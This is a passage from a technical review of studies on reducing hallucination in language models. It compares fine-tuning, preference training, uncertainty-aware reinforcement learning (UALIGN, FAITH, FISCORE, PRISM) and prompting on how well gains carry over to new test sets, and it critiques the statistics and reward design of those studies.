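| SFT on retrieval-backed biographies | 35.7 | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| DPO, own biographies ranked by FActScore | 41.6 | 15.4 | 20.7 |
| DPO, retrieval-backed biographies preferred to its own | 23.5 | 12.7 | 34.9 |

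The two SFT models differ by only 2.2 points, which could be noise with so few biographies. The DPO result is much stronger. The preferred answer always contained details from documents that the model would not have at test time, and the model probably learned to supply such details even without the documents. It wrote about 48 claims per biography, compared with 36 for the model trained on its own ranked biographies.

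Kang and colleagues found a similar problem in the reward models used for reinforcement learning. They trained one on labelled answers from GPT-3.5, which contained true claims that were unfamiliar to Llama 2 7B. It learned to give high scores to unfamiliar claims in general. They trained another on labelled answers from Llama 2 7B, where unfamiliar claims mostly had low scores because Llama's claims about unfamiliar subjects were usually false. After reinforcement learning with the first reward model, 53% of the facts in the generated biographies were true, compared with 64% with the second.

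Lin and colleagues repeated the comparison on a 70-billion-parameter model with 3,200 general instructions. After training on human-written answers, the model had a FActScore of 44.7 on biographies. Replacing those answers with the model's own, only for instructions that called for facts, raised the score to 49.5 with no loss in an automated comparison of helpfulness. On FAVA, a different set of factual instructions, the replacement made almost no difference (54.2 against 54.4). The original model, before fine-tuning, scored 53.1 on biographies when given five examples in its prompt. This was higher than either fine-tuned model, but it wrote fewer supported facts.

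The full method adds DPO on pairs of the model's own answers, some ranked by helpfulness and others by factuality. It scored 47.9 on biographies, compared with 42.3 for standard SFT followed by DPO for helpfulness alone.

### Known against unknown facts

If fine-tuning mostly changes how a model uses its knowledge, a good prompt might reverse the damage. Gong, Huang and Liang (2025) tested this in *From Parameters to Prompts* with the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They split each dataset into known and unknown facts, counting a fact as known if the original model answered correctly at least once under few-shot prompting. They then trained one copy of the model on each part and called the difference in accuracy between the two copies the factuality gap.

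The table gives results for the base Llama model trained on EntityQuestions. Similarity is the average cosine similarity between the test questions and the original test set, measured with a separate text-embedding model.

| Test set | Similarity | Trained on unknown facts | Trained on known facts | Gap at early stopping | Gap after full training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntityQuestions, same relations | – | 28.25 | 40.30 | 12.05 | 13.70 |
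| EntityQuestions, other relations | 0.86 | 30.00 | 39.03 | 9.03 | 7.67 |
| PopQA | 0.82 | 28.17 | 32.58 | 4.41 | 8.26 |
| MMLU | 0.55 | 66.11 | 67.05 | 0.94 | 0.39 |

Gekhman and colleagues saw little harm from unknown examples at early stopping, but Gong and colleagues found a large gap at that point. The results are compatible because Gekhman and colleagues compared a mixed training set with the same set minus its unknown facts, whereas a model trained only on unknown facts has no known examples to learn from. Part of the gap therefore comes from the lack of known examples rather than from harm done by the unknown ones.

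### Closing the gap with a prompt

Gong and colleagues next added worked examples from the known training facts to the prompt. In a second version, each example also included a short analysis by GPT-4o of the person or thing it was about. The table shows the remaining gap for the base Llama model when training and test questions came from the same dataset.

| Dataset and stage | No examples | Few-shot | Few-shot with chain of thought |
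|---|---|---|---|
| EntityQuestions, early stopping | 12.05 | 2.65 | 1.90 |
| EntityQuestions, full training | 13.70 | 7.80 | 3.25 |
| PopQA, early stopping | 5.53 | −0.14 | −1.05 |
| PopQA, full training | 8.57 | 2.20 | 0.77 |
| MMLU, early stopping | 2.55 | 12.80 | 10.77 |
| MMLU, full training | 3.20 | 13.26 | 9.48 |

On the two sets of open questions, the prompt removed most of the gap, mainly by helping the model trained on unknown facts. That model's accuracy on EntityQuestions rose from 28.25% to 41.55% at early stopping. Merely rewording the questions lowered accuracy and left a large gap. Examples built from unknown facts helped less than those built from known facts.

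These results look somewhat better than they are because Gong and colleagues tried three sets of examples and reported the one that worked best for the model trained on unknown facts. They also compared the two fine-tuned models with each other, but not with the original model under the same prompts. A small gap between them therefore shows that the choice of training facts no longer matters much, but even with the prompt, both may still recall less than the original model could.

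Prompts did not close the gap on every task. On MMLU, the gap grew about fivefold at early stopping because examples helped the model trained on known facts more than they helped the other model. On biographies, the gap stayed near 3 FActScore points.

Gong and colleagues also trained one copy of Llama-3.3-70B on ordinary questions and another on questions with stray symbols inserted into the names, which stopped the model from recognising them. They tested each copy on the kind of question it was trained on. The gap between the two was 38 points at early stopping, and a prompt telling the model to remove the symbols first cut it to under 3. This shows that an instruction can override a habit learned in fine-tuning. However, the test is an easy case for prompting, because the model had already stored the facts and only needed to decipher the names.

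A prompt can also hide differences between training sets. With worked examples in the prompt, a model trained on a random 5% of PopQA did about as well as one trained on all of it. Gong and colleagues point out that researchers who use few-shot tests to compare ways of selecting training data may therefore miss real differences.

### An explanation in terms of graphs

Gong and colleagues explain their results with a simplified one-layer transformer, whose knowledge they treat as a graph. For a relation such as "was born in", an arrow runs from a person to a place if the model gives that place as the answer. Names with similar internal vectors are neighbours. Training on a fact adds an arrow, but the update also shifts nearby vectors, so it can add arrows from the person's neighbours to the place's neighbours.

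Known facts tend to have many neighbours because a few-shot prompt relies on resemblance to its examples. Training on one known fact therefore adds several arrows, while training on an unknown fact usually adds only one. If test questions are spread evenly over all possible arrows, the gap is proportional to |E_kn| − |E_unk|, the difference in the number of arrows between the two trained models.

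A prompt temporarily adds the same arrows, E_P, to both models. The gap is then proportional to

$$\big(|E_{kn}| - |E_{unk}|\big) - \big(|E_{kn}\cap E_P| - |E_{unk}\cap E_P|\big)$$

Suppose the first model has 100 arrows, the second has 60, and the prompt supplies 30. The first model already has 25 of those 30 and the second has 10, so their totals rise to 105 and 80, and the gap shrinks from 40 to 25.

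The proof assumes that the prompt's arrows overlap more with those of the model trained on known facts. The result follows directly from this assumption, so the theory adds little evidence of its own. The researchers concede that the theory does not fully explain the results on MMLU and biographies. Training in this account also only adds arrows, which can explain why a model learns more from known facts, but not why PaLM 2-S lost answers it had reliably given before.

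Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, offer an explanation that does cover lost answers. They worked mainly with Qwen2.5-1.5B and used fictional people to control which facts the model had seen. Training on unknown facts made the model give less weight to the person's name when answering, and more to the surrounding words. Much of the harm disappeared when the researchers added a penalty that kept the model's attention patterns close to their original state, which suggests that the shift in attention is a cause of the errors. The shift could also explain why few-shot prompts help, if worked examples direct the model back to the name, but the experiments didn't test this.

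### Is the harm local, or does multiple choice hide it?

The gap nearly disappears on MMLU. The harm may be confined to questions that resemble the training data, or a multiple-choice test may be unable to reveal it. MMLU lists the right answer among the options, so the model has to recognise it rather than recall it, and can't invent a false name or date. Many questions also depend more on calculation or reasoning than on stored facts.

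The evidence that the effect is mostly local comes from open questions. Dang and colleagues trained models on unknown facts of one type, such as birth years, and known facts of three other types. Accuracy fell by 29 points on average for the type with unknown facts, by 1.5 points for the other three, and by 3.5 points on real questions from EntityQuestions. Accuracy probably fell less on the three other types than on the real questions because training included known facts of those types.

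They also used reasoning questions about the same people to test whether similar wording or similar meaning matters more. Performance fell by 25.6% on the trained task itself, by 16.6% on questions with similar wording but a different meaning (such as asking whether a birth year is even instead of odd), and by only 6.7% on questions with the same meaning in different words. The harm therefore spreads mainly through shared wording, and MMLU's long questions with lettered options share little wording with "Where is Benedict located?"

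Multiple-choice tests can still detect the harm, however. When Gong and colleagues trained on MMLU itself, the gap was about 3 points, rising to about 13 with worked examples in the prompt. The lower figure may reflect trouble with the answer format. Without worked examples, the Llama models trained on MMLU scored only 34% to 37% on it, while those trained on EntityQuestions scored about 67%, so the two tests were probably not prompted or scored in the same way. Kang and colleagues' experiment with the letters B and C also shows that unfamiliar training examples can change multiple-choice answers.

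Distance may not explain the whole drop. In Gong and colleagues' theory, the upper limit on the gap shrinks with the square of the similarity. A fall in similarity from 0.86 to 0.55 would reduce a 9-point gap to about 3.7 points, but the observed gap was 0.94. A gap below the upper limit is consistent with the theory, but the test format may also have contributed.

The evidence thus favors the local reading, but only a weak form of it, in which harm fades gradually with distance from the fine-tuning data. Wu, Ni and colleagues (2025) report that unfamiliar knowledge in general instruction data reduces truthfulness even on unseen tasks. The MMLU result adds little because that test changed the subject, wording and format at once. Running the EntityQuestions test in multiple-choice form would show how much of the gap the format hides.

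Dang and colleagues found that the order of examples matters when training on new facts. They trained a model on unknown facts first and kept the known ones, a fifth of the data, for the end. It was nearly as accurate as a model trained entirely on known facts, and much more accurate than one trained on the same examples in random order.

### Correcting facts without losing other abilities

Filtering out every unfamiliar answer may also remove useful lessons in style, reasoning or following instructions. Xu, Zheng and Song (2026), in *PRISM*, keep the whole answer and weaken training only on doubtful facts. They split each target answer into single facts, estimate how risky each sentence is, and pass that risk on to later sentences that depend on it. The loss becomes

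$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{comp}}$$

The second term penalises high confidence in the target words of risky factual passages, and λ sets its strength. The penalty applies only if the target word is the model's first choice and would remain so after losing some probability. Suppose the model gives a target word a probability of 0.9, and the estimated risk is 0.5. The method calculates the effect of cutting that probability to 0.45 and sharing the remaining 0.55 among the other words in proportion to their original probabilities. If another word started at 0.05, it would rise to 0.275, still below 0.45, so the penalty applies. If it started at 0.09, it would rise to 0.495 and overtake the target, so the penalty doesn't apply.

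Xu and colleagues trained three base models on real user requests with answers written by DeepSeek-V3, so many of the answers probably contained facts that the smaller models lacked. The table compares PRISM with plain SFT. The general score averages results on tests of knowledge, mathematics, coding and following instructions.

| Model | Factual score, SFT | Factual score, PRISM | General score, SFT | General score, PRISM |
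|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 74.01 | 74.49 | 75.35 | 77.06 |
| Qwen3-8B | 72.98 | 75.73 | 73.86 | 77.78 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.47 | 72.91 | 47.31 | 47.97 |

The gains are modest. On Qwen3-8B, the average score on general tests rose only because the instruction-following score rose by 16 points. The mathematics score fell by more than 2 points.

The researchers say that a stronger penalty improves factual accuracy but weakens other abilities. Their results on Qwen3-4B support only the second claim. Strengthening the penalty by raising λ from 0.1 to 1.0 lowered the general score from 77.06 to 73.85, and the factual score also fell slightly, from 74.49 to 74.10.

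The factual score is also weak evidence that the models invent fewer facts from memory, because its PopQA and TriviaQA questions came with five retrieved passages and its third test checked whether answers agreed with a supplied text. PRISM may instead have improved how the models use sources.

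## Does training still beat prompting when the questions change?

Training takes far more resources than writing a prompt, so it should beat a good prompt on new questions as well as familiar ones. Two studies tested this by comparing prompts and trained models side by side. Xue and colleagues compared UALIGN with three kinds of prompt and six other methods. *FAITH* (Dong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) extended UALIGN and reused much of its set-up. Both groups trained Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B on TriviaQA, SciQ (science exam questions) and NQ-Open (questions that people typed into Google).

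On new questions, most of the trained models had lower precision than a prompt with two worked examples. UALIGN and FAITH, which give the model an estimate of its own uncertainty along with each question, performed better. But their lead over the best prompt was small, and in one case a prompt did better.

### Measuring uncertainty by sampling

Both methods begin by sampling answers from the model before training. UALIGN samples ten answers per question at a temperature of 0.2, which keeps them close to the model's most likely answer, and calculates two numbers from them. The confidence score is the share of answers that are right, so it requires the correct answer. Semantic entropy measures how much the answers differ in meaning, whether or not any of them is right.

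Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, introduced this second measure because ordinary entropy treats two wordings of one answer as two answers. Suppose a model names the capital of France as "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with probability 0.4 and "London" with probability 0.1. The entropy of the three strings is 0.94. The first two mean the same thing, and merging them gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and an entropy of only 0.33. In general,

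$$SE(x) = -\sum_{c} p(c\mid x)\,\log p(c\mid x)$$

where each c is a cluster of answers to question x that share a meaning. Two answers belong to the same cluster if each implies the other in the context of the question. Kuhn and colleagues used a small language model to judge this, and it agreed with their own labels 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA. They calculated p(c | x) by adding up the model's probabilities for the answers in a cluster, whereas Xue and colleagues used the cluster's share of the ten samples.

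Clustering treats two answers as either the same or different, so "Paris" and "northern France" count as entirely different answers. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) describes a generalisation, kernel language entropy, that counts related answers as partly agreeing.

Entropy can distinguish between questions that have the same low confidence score. Suppose four of the ten answers are right. If the other six all give the same wrong answer, the entropy is 0.67 and the right answer is in the minority. If the other six are all different, the entropy is 1.75 and the right answer is the most common one. Xue and colleagues argue that a model can learn to give the right answer in the second case, where a rule based on confidence alone would make it refuse. But low entropy doesn't guarantee that an answer is right, since a model that gives the same wrong answer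 ten times has an entropy of zero.

### How UALIGN uses the two numbers

A user's question comes without a correct answer, so the confidence score has to be predicted. Xue and colleagues trained two small add-ons to the model that predict confidence and entropy from the question alone. They also trained a reward model, which takes a question, an answer and the two numbers and predicts whether the answer is right. If all ten sampled answers to a training question were wrong, they changed the target answer to "Sorry, I don't know."

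In the PPO stage, the model receives a question x with its predicted confidence c and entropy e, and writes an answer y. Training maximises

$$r = \theta(x, y, c, e) - \beta\,\text{KL}\big[\pi_\theta(x,c,e)\,\|\,\pi_o(x)\big]$$

The first term is the reward model's score, and the second is PPO's usual penalty for drifting from the original model, π_o. The model also receives the two predicted numbers at test time, so UALIGN changes the prompt as well as the weights. The plain PPO baseline is the same method without the numbers, so it is the most informative comparison.

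### Results on LSQA

The out-of-domain set, LSQA, contains 1,025 questions about the society, geography and culture of the UK, the US, France, China, Japan and Thailand. The dataset is multilingual, but Xue and colleagues used only the English questions, so the test changed the topics but kept the same language. They took the worked examples for these prompts from TriviaQA because they judged that the two sets cover largely overlapping knowledge. The comparison is fair because neither the worked examples nor the training data came from LSQA. However, the overlap means that the new questions were not very different from the old ones.

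The table shows precision on known questions. The in-domain figures are averages over the three familiar test sets. Two printed averages (68.03 for PPO on Llama-3 and 70.82 for UALIGN on Mistral) don't match their columns, so the table gives recalculated values.

| Method | Llama-3, in-domain | Llama-3, LSQA | Mistral, in-domain | Mistral, LSQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot prompt | 65.62 | 77.35 | 66.21 | 74.09 |
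| Few-shot prompt with a refusal | 60.98 | 66.67 | 62.48 | 72.27 |
| Chain-of-thought prompt | 65.45 | 73.96 | 67.69 | 79.24 |
| SFT | 61.46 | 68.09 | 63.74 | 68.33 |
| SFT with activation steering (ITI) | 62.21 | 68.52 | 64.22 | 67.73 |
| R-Tuning | 64.04 | 71.54 | 59.49 | 64.67 |
| DPO | 64.32 | 71.09 | 63.19 | 67.82 |
| PPO | 68.70 | 72.18 | 68.11 | 74.49 |
| RLKF | 68.11 | 74.95 | 67.72 | 74.19 |
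| UALIGN | 70.72 | 79.56 | 69.83 | 76.29 |

RLKF is a variant of PPO whose reward model learns from the model's internal states. With Llama-3, PPO beat the few-shot prompt by 3.1 points in-domain but lost to it by 5.2 points on LSQA. RLKF also led in-domain but trailed on LSQA. A developer who tested only on familiar questions would have chosen PPO and got a less accurate model on LSQA. With Mistral, PPO and RLKF stayed slightly ahead of the few-shot prompt on LSQA, but chain-of-thought prompting beat both by about 5 points.

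The choice of prompt mattered as much as the choice of training method. On LSQA, the best prompt was few-shot for Llama-3 and chain of thought for Mistral. Replacing one of the two worked examples with a refusal lowered Llama-3's precision by 10.7 points. It also lowered the truthfulness rate from 52.98% to 50.24%, even though refusing unknown questions raises that rate. The model apparently learned to refuse, or to answer differently, without learning which questions it couldn't answer.

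On LSQA with Llama-3, UALIGN was the only trained model to beat every prompt. With Mistral, its precision was 2.95 points lower than chain of thought's, but its truthfulness rate was 0.30 points higher (52.89% against 52.59%). It probably offset the lower precision by refusing more of the unknown questions.

These differences between prompts make the transfer ratio unstable. For UALIGN on Llama-3, the ratio is 0.43 against few-shot prompting but 1.06 against chain of thought, where the gains are 5.27 points in-domain and 5.60 on LSQA. On Mistral, the ratio is 0.61 against few-shot prompting, but against chain of thought UALIGN gains 2.14 points in-domain and loses 2.95 on LSQA. Saying that training "transfers" therefore means little without specifying the prompt and the model.

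### What the uncertainty estimates add

With Llama-3, UALIGN beat plain PPO by 2.0 points in-domain and by 7.4 points on the new questions in LSQA, so the two numbers it adds to PPO helped more when the questions changed. With Mistral, the gains were about the same, at 1.7 points in-domain and 1.8 points on LSQA.

Xue and colleagues also removed confidence and entropy one at a time. On LSQA, removing confidence lowered precision by 5.3 points for Llama-3 and 3.1 for Mistral, while removing entropy lowered it by 3.4 and 1.0 points. Confidence seems to matter more, probably because it is the only one of the two that depends on whether the answers were right.

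The numbers also made the reward model more accurate at judging answers. For Llama-3, accuracy rose from 82.3% to 86.7% on TriviaQA and from 70.1% to 74.6% on LSQA. But Llama-3 never trained on LSQA, so better judgments of LSQA answers can't have helped it directly. Llama-3's gain on LSQA must come from better rewards on the training questions or from the numbers in the prompt. Giving the trained model random numbers at test time would help to separate these two effects.

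Part of the improvement came from more reliable recall. Of the 9,960 TriviaQA test questions, Llama-3 answered 2,404 correctly less than a quarter of the time before training and 2,116 after. The number it answered correctly at least three-quarters of the time rose from 4,261 to 4,469. These shifts are modest, as one would expect from a method that penalises drift from the original model.

### Activation steering as a baseline

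Activation steering leaves the training data and the prompt alone and changes the model's internal signals while it writes. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, developed the version that Xue and colleagues tested, known as ITI. A language model contains hundreds of attention heads, components that pass information between words. Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier on each head's output to tell true answers from false ones. They selected the heads where this worked best, and calculated the direction θ from the average output for false answers to the average output for true ones. As the model writes each word, ITI adds

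$$\alpha\,\sigma\,\theta$$

to the output of each selected head, where σ is the typical spread of outputs along that direction and α sets the strength. If α is too high, the model says "I have no comment" too often.

In the original experiments, few-shot prompting on its own beat both supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and inference-time intervention (ITI). Li and colleagues tested LLaMA-7B on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions about common misconceptions, and scored it by multiplying the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones. The model scored 30.5% with none of these methods, 36.1% after SFT, 43.5% with ITI and 49.5% with few-shot prompting. Combining ITI with few-shot prompting gave 51.4%.

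The same directions also raised accuracy on other datasets, from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions, the source of NQ-Open, and from 89.6% to 91.1% on TriviaQA. But the model only had to give the true answer a higher probability than a false one written by GPT-4. That is much easier than producing the answer, so the result doesn't show that steering helps a model recall facts.

Xue and colleagues combined ITI with SFT on the question sets, so its low scores are a poor measure of steering alone. Adding steering to SFT barely changed precision on LSQA (+0.4 points for Llama-3 and −0.6 for Mistral), so the deficit against prompting came from the SFT.

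### FAITH puts uncertainty into words

UALIGN's prompts contain raw numbers, such as "Conf: 0.833". Dong and colleagues suspected that language models make better use of words, so FAITH replaces the numbers with one of four descriptions. FAITH samples six answers to each question and chooses the description based on whether any answer is right and whether all six have the same meaning.

| Description in the prompt | Any of the six right? | Do all six agree? |
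|---|---|---|
| Has knowledge, honest | Yes | Yes |
| Has knowledge, not honest | Yes | No |
| Lacks knowledge, honest | No | Yes |
| Lacks knowledge, not honest | No | No |

"Honest" here means only that the answers agree. A model that gives the same false date six times counts as honest, although most people would call that a confident hallucination. The label also depends on luck, because a model that gives its usual answer 90% of the time has only about a 53% chance of giving it in all six samples.

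Dong and colleagues justify sampling six answers per question with a significance test. If the model had a 50% chance of answering correctly, it would give six wrong answers in a row only 1.6% of the time. Six wrong answers therefore rule out good recall but not weak recall. If the model gets a question right 20% of the time, there is still a 26% chance that all six answers will be wrong and the question will be labeled "lacks knowledge".

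Fine-tuning teaches the model to answer with the description in the prompt, and a separate estimator predicts the description for new questions. Dong and colleagues also tried replacing the estimator with six answers sampled at test time, which raised precision slightly in most cases. This is at best an upper limit, because deciding whether the model "has knowledge" requires the correct answer. Even with access to the correct answers, Llama-3's precision on new questions rose by only 0.54 points, so a better estimator would probably add little.

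### A reward that cannot change the best answer

FAITH then applies PPO with a reward in two parts:

$$R = \mathbb{1}[\text{the answer is correct}] + R_{\text{uncertainty}}(s)$$

The second part is +2, +1, −1 or −2, depending on the description s. Dong and colleagues say this discourages guessing, because a reward for correctness alone doesn't depend on how certain the model was.

The formula doesn't support that explanation. The description is fixed for each question before the model answers, so every answer to the same question gets the same bonus or penalty. The expected reward is therefore the probability of a correct answer plus a constant, and the constant doesn't change how the answers rank. As described, the reward also gives a refusal no more credit than a wrong guess, which is the incentive that Kalai and colleagues blame for hallucination.

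PPO still raised average in-domain precision on Llama-3 by 1.5 points over FAITH's fine-tuning stage, compared with 0.5 points for UALIGN in the same table. FAITH's larger gain might come from how the learned reward model behaves in practice, or from different training settings. Training FAITH with only the first part of the reward would show whether the second part has any effect.

The evidence that descriptions work better than numbers is clearer, but the advantage doesn't hold everywhere. With fine-tuning alone, FAITH's descriptions beat UALIGN's numbers in-domain by 2.1 points on Llama-3 and 6.2 on Mistral. On new questions, the descriptions were 0.8 points better on Llama-3 but 3.4 points worse on Mistral.

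### Retrieval and the transfer ratios

In FAITH's last step, a separately trained model reads the first answer and three passages retrieved from Wikipedia, then writes a final answer. In one case, the first answer named *North by Northwest* as the Bond film whose title song Rita Coolidge sang, and the passages led the model to the correct answer, *Octopussy*. In another, the first answer correctly named the French Open as the tournament Pete Sampras never won, but passages about a defeat at Wimbledon led the model to change the answer to Wimbledon. Of the TriviaQA changes that Dong and colleagues classified as fixing or breaking an answer, 87% were fixes. On SciQ, fixes did not outnumber new errors.

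The out-of-domain test used 1,348 questions from WebQuestions, a set collected from the web around 2013. Most questions in the set are about a single person, place or thing. The only prompting method in Dong and colleagues' table is chain of thought, which had no access to Wikipedia, so comparing it with the full version of FAITH mixes the effects of training and retrieval. The table also includes FAITH without retrieval, which is the fairer comparison. The gains below are in points of precision over chain of thought.

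| Model and version | In-domain gain | WebQuestions gain | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, with retrieval | 8.81 | 2.02 | 0.23 |
| Llama-3, without retrieval | 8.34 | 1.34 | 0.16 |
| Mistral, with retrieval | 4.53 | 4.61 | 1.02 |
| Mistral, without retrieval | 4.74 | 2.05 | 0.43 |

With retrieval, FAITH's whole gain on Mistral seems to carry over to new questions, but more than half of that gain on WebQuestions came from retrieval. Without retrieval, less than half of the in-domain gain carried over on Mistral, and about a sixth on Llama-3. These shares are higher when measured by truthfulness rate, at about 0.47 for Mistral and 0.66 for Llama-3.

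Leaving out plain few-shot prompting may make FAITH look better than it should against prompting. On LSQA, few-shot prompting beat chain of thought by 3.4 points with Llama-3. If it had a similar lead on WebQuestions, it would also have beaten FAITH, with or without retrieval. The omission probably matters less for Mistral, which did better with chain of thought than with few-shot prompting.

### Copied baselines and shifting labels

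Dong and colleagues did not rerun all of the older methods on the in-domain test sets. Their results there for chain of thought, SFT, DPO and UALIGN match Xue and colleagues' to the second decimal on both models, including an incorrect average of 70.82. Because of that error, UALIGN with retrieval has a lower printed average for Mistral (70.48) than UALIGN without it, even though it scores higher on all three sets.

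Reusing published results is common, but it means that the two methods differ in training settings as well as design. Dong and colleagues fine-tuned for three passes through the data instead of two, with a higher learning rate and larger add-ons. Some of FAITH's in-domain lead could come from these settings. The earlier paper did not include WebQuestions, so the baseline scores on that dataset must be new.

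FAITH's own averages contain smaller discrepancies. The paper prints average truthfulness rates for Llama-3 of 45.73% with retrieval and 45.69% without, which would mean that retrieval made almost no difference in-domain. Recalculating them from the columns gives 46.09% and 45.34%, a gap of 0.75 points. The precision averages are off by only 0.05 points, too little to affect the transfer ratios.

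The number of samples is a more serious problem, because the questions in the known group are easier when fewer samples are used. Dong and colleagues say they used six samples to match UALIGN, but Xue and colleagues report using ten. If Dong and colleagues also used six samples for scoring, the smaller number would raise FAITH's precision.

This probably doesn't explain FAITH's in-domain lead. When Dong and colleagues increased the number of samples to ten, average precision without retrieval rose from 73.79% to 75.13%. On WebQuestions, going from six samples to twelve lowered precision from 67.31% to 66.15%, almost level with chain of thought at 65.97%, but raised the truthfulness rate from 33.75% to 38.28%. If the model rarely refuses, dividing the truthfulness rate by precision gives the share of questions labelled known, which would have grown from 50% to 58%. Both changes could then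 come from relabelling, with no real change in the model.

### Small leads and lenient marking

Neither paper reports error bars for these comparisons, but the test set sizes give a rough idea of the noise. The truthfulness rate includes every known question answered correctly, so it can't be lower than precision multiplied by the share of known questions. This means at most 67% of LSQA, or about 684 questions, can count as known for Llama-3. UALIGN's 2.2-point lead over few-shot prompting is therefore at most 15 questions. If one method was right and the other wrong on more than about 60 questions, which is quite likely, a lead of that size could be chance.

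By the same calculation, FAITH without retrieval beats chain of thought on WebQuestions by at most 8 questions on Llama-3 and 18 on Mistral. Larger differences, such as SFT's 9-point deficit on LSQA, are much harder to attribute to chance. So the evidence that ordinary fine-tuning does worse than a good prompt is stronger than the evidence that UALIGN or FAITH does better.

Both papers also mark answers leniently, counting an answer as right if it contains the reference answer or the reference answer contains it. This sensibly accepts "the city of Paris" for "Paris", but it also accepts "Paris or Rome", and it accepts "Paris" when the answer is "Paris, Texas". Xue and colleagues chose this rule after testing it on 20 answers, where it made two mistakes. But they picked only answers that exact matching had misjudged, so the test gives little evidence of how often the lenient rule accepts wrong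 answers.

Scoring errors may affect some methods more than others. Fine-tuning teaches a model to give short answers like the reference answers, while prompted models may write longer answers, which are more likely to contain the right words by accident. Having people mark a few hundred answers from each method would show whether the scoring rule favours one of them.

### Evidence from more than one new test set

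Each paper has only one out-of-domain set, and other work shows that results can vary widely between sets. *KARL* (2026) compared another reinforcement learning method with a prompt that told the model to abstain when uncertain. In one comparison, training cut wrong answers by 20.3 points in-domain and by 15.9, 13.2 and 0.6 points on three other sets. The net truthfulness score rose by 23.6 points in-domain and changed by +17.9, +13.0 and −0.2 points on the others, so the transfer ratios for that score are 0.76, 0.55 and about zero. On the last set, the prompted model already answered more than 80% of questions correctly, so there was less to gain.

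An and Xu (2025), in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, also tested on three new sets: TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SciQ. They trained on Pararel, a set of fill-in-the-blank facts. Their method, FISCORE, samples ten answers to each question, each marked "sure" or "unsure", with "unsure" counted as an abstention. It rewards the model for marking an answer "sure" when at least five of the ten share that answer's meaning, and "unsure" otherwise. A further reward for correct answers discourages the model from confidently repeating one false answer.

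Their score runs from 0 to 100. It combines success at answering questions the original model got right with success at abstaining on those it got wrong. The table gives the average over the three new sets. One of the two prompts includes few-shot examples with refusals, and the other asks the model for "sure" or "unsure".

| Method | Llama-3, Pararel | Llama-3, new sets | Qwen2.5, Pararel | Qwen2.5, new sets |
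|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with refusals | 63.2 | 50.7 | 64.1 | 41.5 |
| "Sure or unsure" prompt | 69.3 | 36.3 | 80.2 | 49.7 |
| R-Tuning | 79.0 | 44.2 | 82.7 | 47.1 |
| FISCORE | 74.3 | 64.8 | 76.6 | 70.8 |

R-Tuning beat both prompts in-domain but fell behind the better prompt on new questions. Xue and colleagues saw the same reversal with PPO on Llama-3. FISCORE led by more than 14 points on new questions on both models, a much larger lead than UALIGN's or FAITH's. An and Xu used the same lenient marking, but that is unlikely to explain a lead this large.

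The larger lead comes partly from what the score measures. It gives a lot of weight to abstaining, which two short prompts do badly. It also leaves out the plain few-shot prompt, because that prompt defines which questions count as known. On the three new sets, Llama-3 with the plain prompt answered 56.9% of questions correctly on average, compared with 45.3% for FISCORE, though FISCORE was much better at signalling doubt.

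## Does training on biographies make a model accurate elsewhere?

UALIGN, FAITH and FISCORE were trained and tested on short questions. For long answers, researchers have mostly trained on biographies, because software can check a biography against the person's Wikipedia article. The gains usually carry over to other kinds of long answers, but they are much smaller there. On short questions, the same training has often lowered accuracy, and it made one model far worse at rejecting false assumptions.

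### Preference pairs without human labels

Professional fact-checkers need about nine minutes to check one biography, which makes hand-labelled training data expensive. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) automated the labelling in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*. They sampled ten biographies of each person from a model, scored each for truthfulness, and paired every biography with every other, giving 45 pairs per person, minus ties. The higher-scoring biography in each pair became the preferred answer for DPO.

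They tried two ways of scoring. One is FActScore, with GPT-3.5 extracting the claims and a small Llama model checking them. The other needs no reference text. GPT-3.5 turns each claim into a question, such as "In what year was Yo-Yo Ma born?", and Llama-1-7B answers it 20 times. The claim's score is the share of answers that agree with the most common one, and the biography's score is the average over its claims. A later variant, expected confidence, uses

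$$\sum_i p_i^2$$

where p_i is the share of samples that give answer i. If 70% of the samples say 1955 and 30% say 1953, the original score is 0.7 and the expected confidence is 0.58. Both scores share a weakness with semantic entropy, since a claim that the model gets wrong in the same way every time scores a perfect 1.

### What "held-out topics" meant

The abstract of Tian and colleagues' 2023 preprint reports better factuality on "held-out topics", which were 59 people and 50 medical conditions that did not appear in the training data. But the test was in-domain, because they trained one model to write biographies and another to answer medical questions, then tested each on the task it was trained for.

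The in-domain gains were large. In the published version, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models for Factuality*, used 125 test people and 100 test conditions. With FActScore pairs, 88.0% of the claims in Llama-2's biographies were correct, compared with 68.7% after plain SFT. On medical questions the figures were 80.9% and 62.7%. Confidence pairs gave smaller gains, reaching about 80% on biographies and 71% on medical questions. Human raters also checked 25 biographies from each of two Llama-1 models and found that accuracy rose from 58% after SFT to 85% after training on FActScore pairs, so the gain does not depend on one automatic metric. (The published abstract says that the method cut the error rate of biographies by 53% relative to Llama-2-Chat. By the paper's own results it cut the rate by 47%, from 22.6% to 12.0%, and 53% is the share of the error rate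 that remained.)

### From biographies to medical questions

The published version also adds a test across tasks, in which Tian and colleagues trained Llama-2-Chat on biographies and tested it on medical questions, then did the reverse. The table gives the number of correct and incorrect claims per answer, and the average share of claims that were correct.

| FActScore training | Biographies: correct / incorrect | Share correct | Medical: correct / incorrect | Share correct |
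|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.41 / 6.30 | 77.4% | 9.61 / 6.69 | 61.9% |
| On the same task | 20.02 / 4.38 | 82.1% | 11.94 / 6.21 | 66.7% |
| On the other task | 21.06 / 5.45 | 79.6% | 11.56 / 6.66 | 63.5% |

Biography training raised the biography score by 4.7 points and the medical score by 1.6, a transfer ratio of 0.34. The ratio for medical training transferring to biographies was 0.46. The biography-trained model made almost exactly as many false medical claims per answer as before, so it did not hallucinate less. Its medical score improved because it added about two correct claims per answer.

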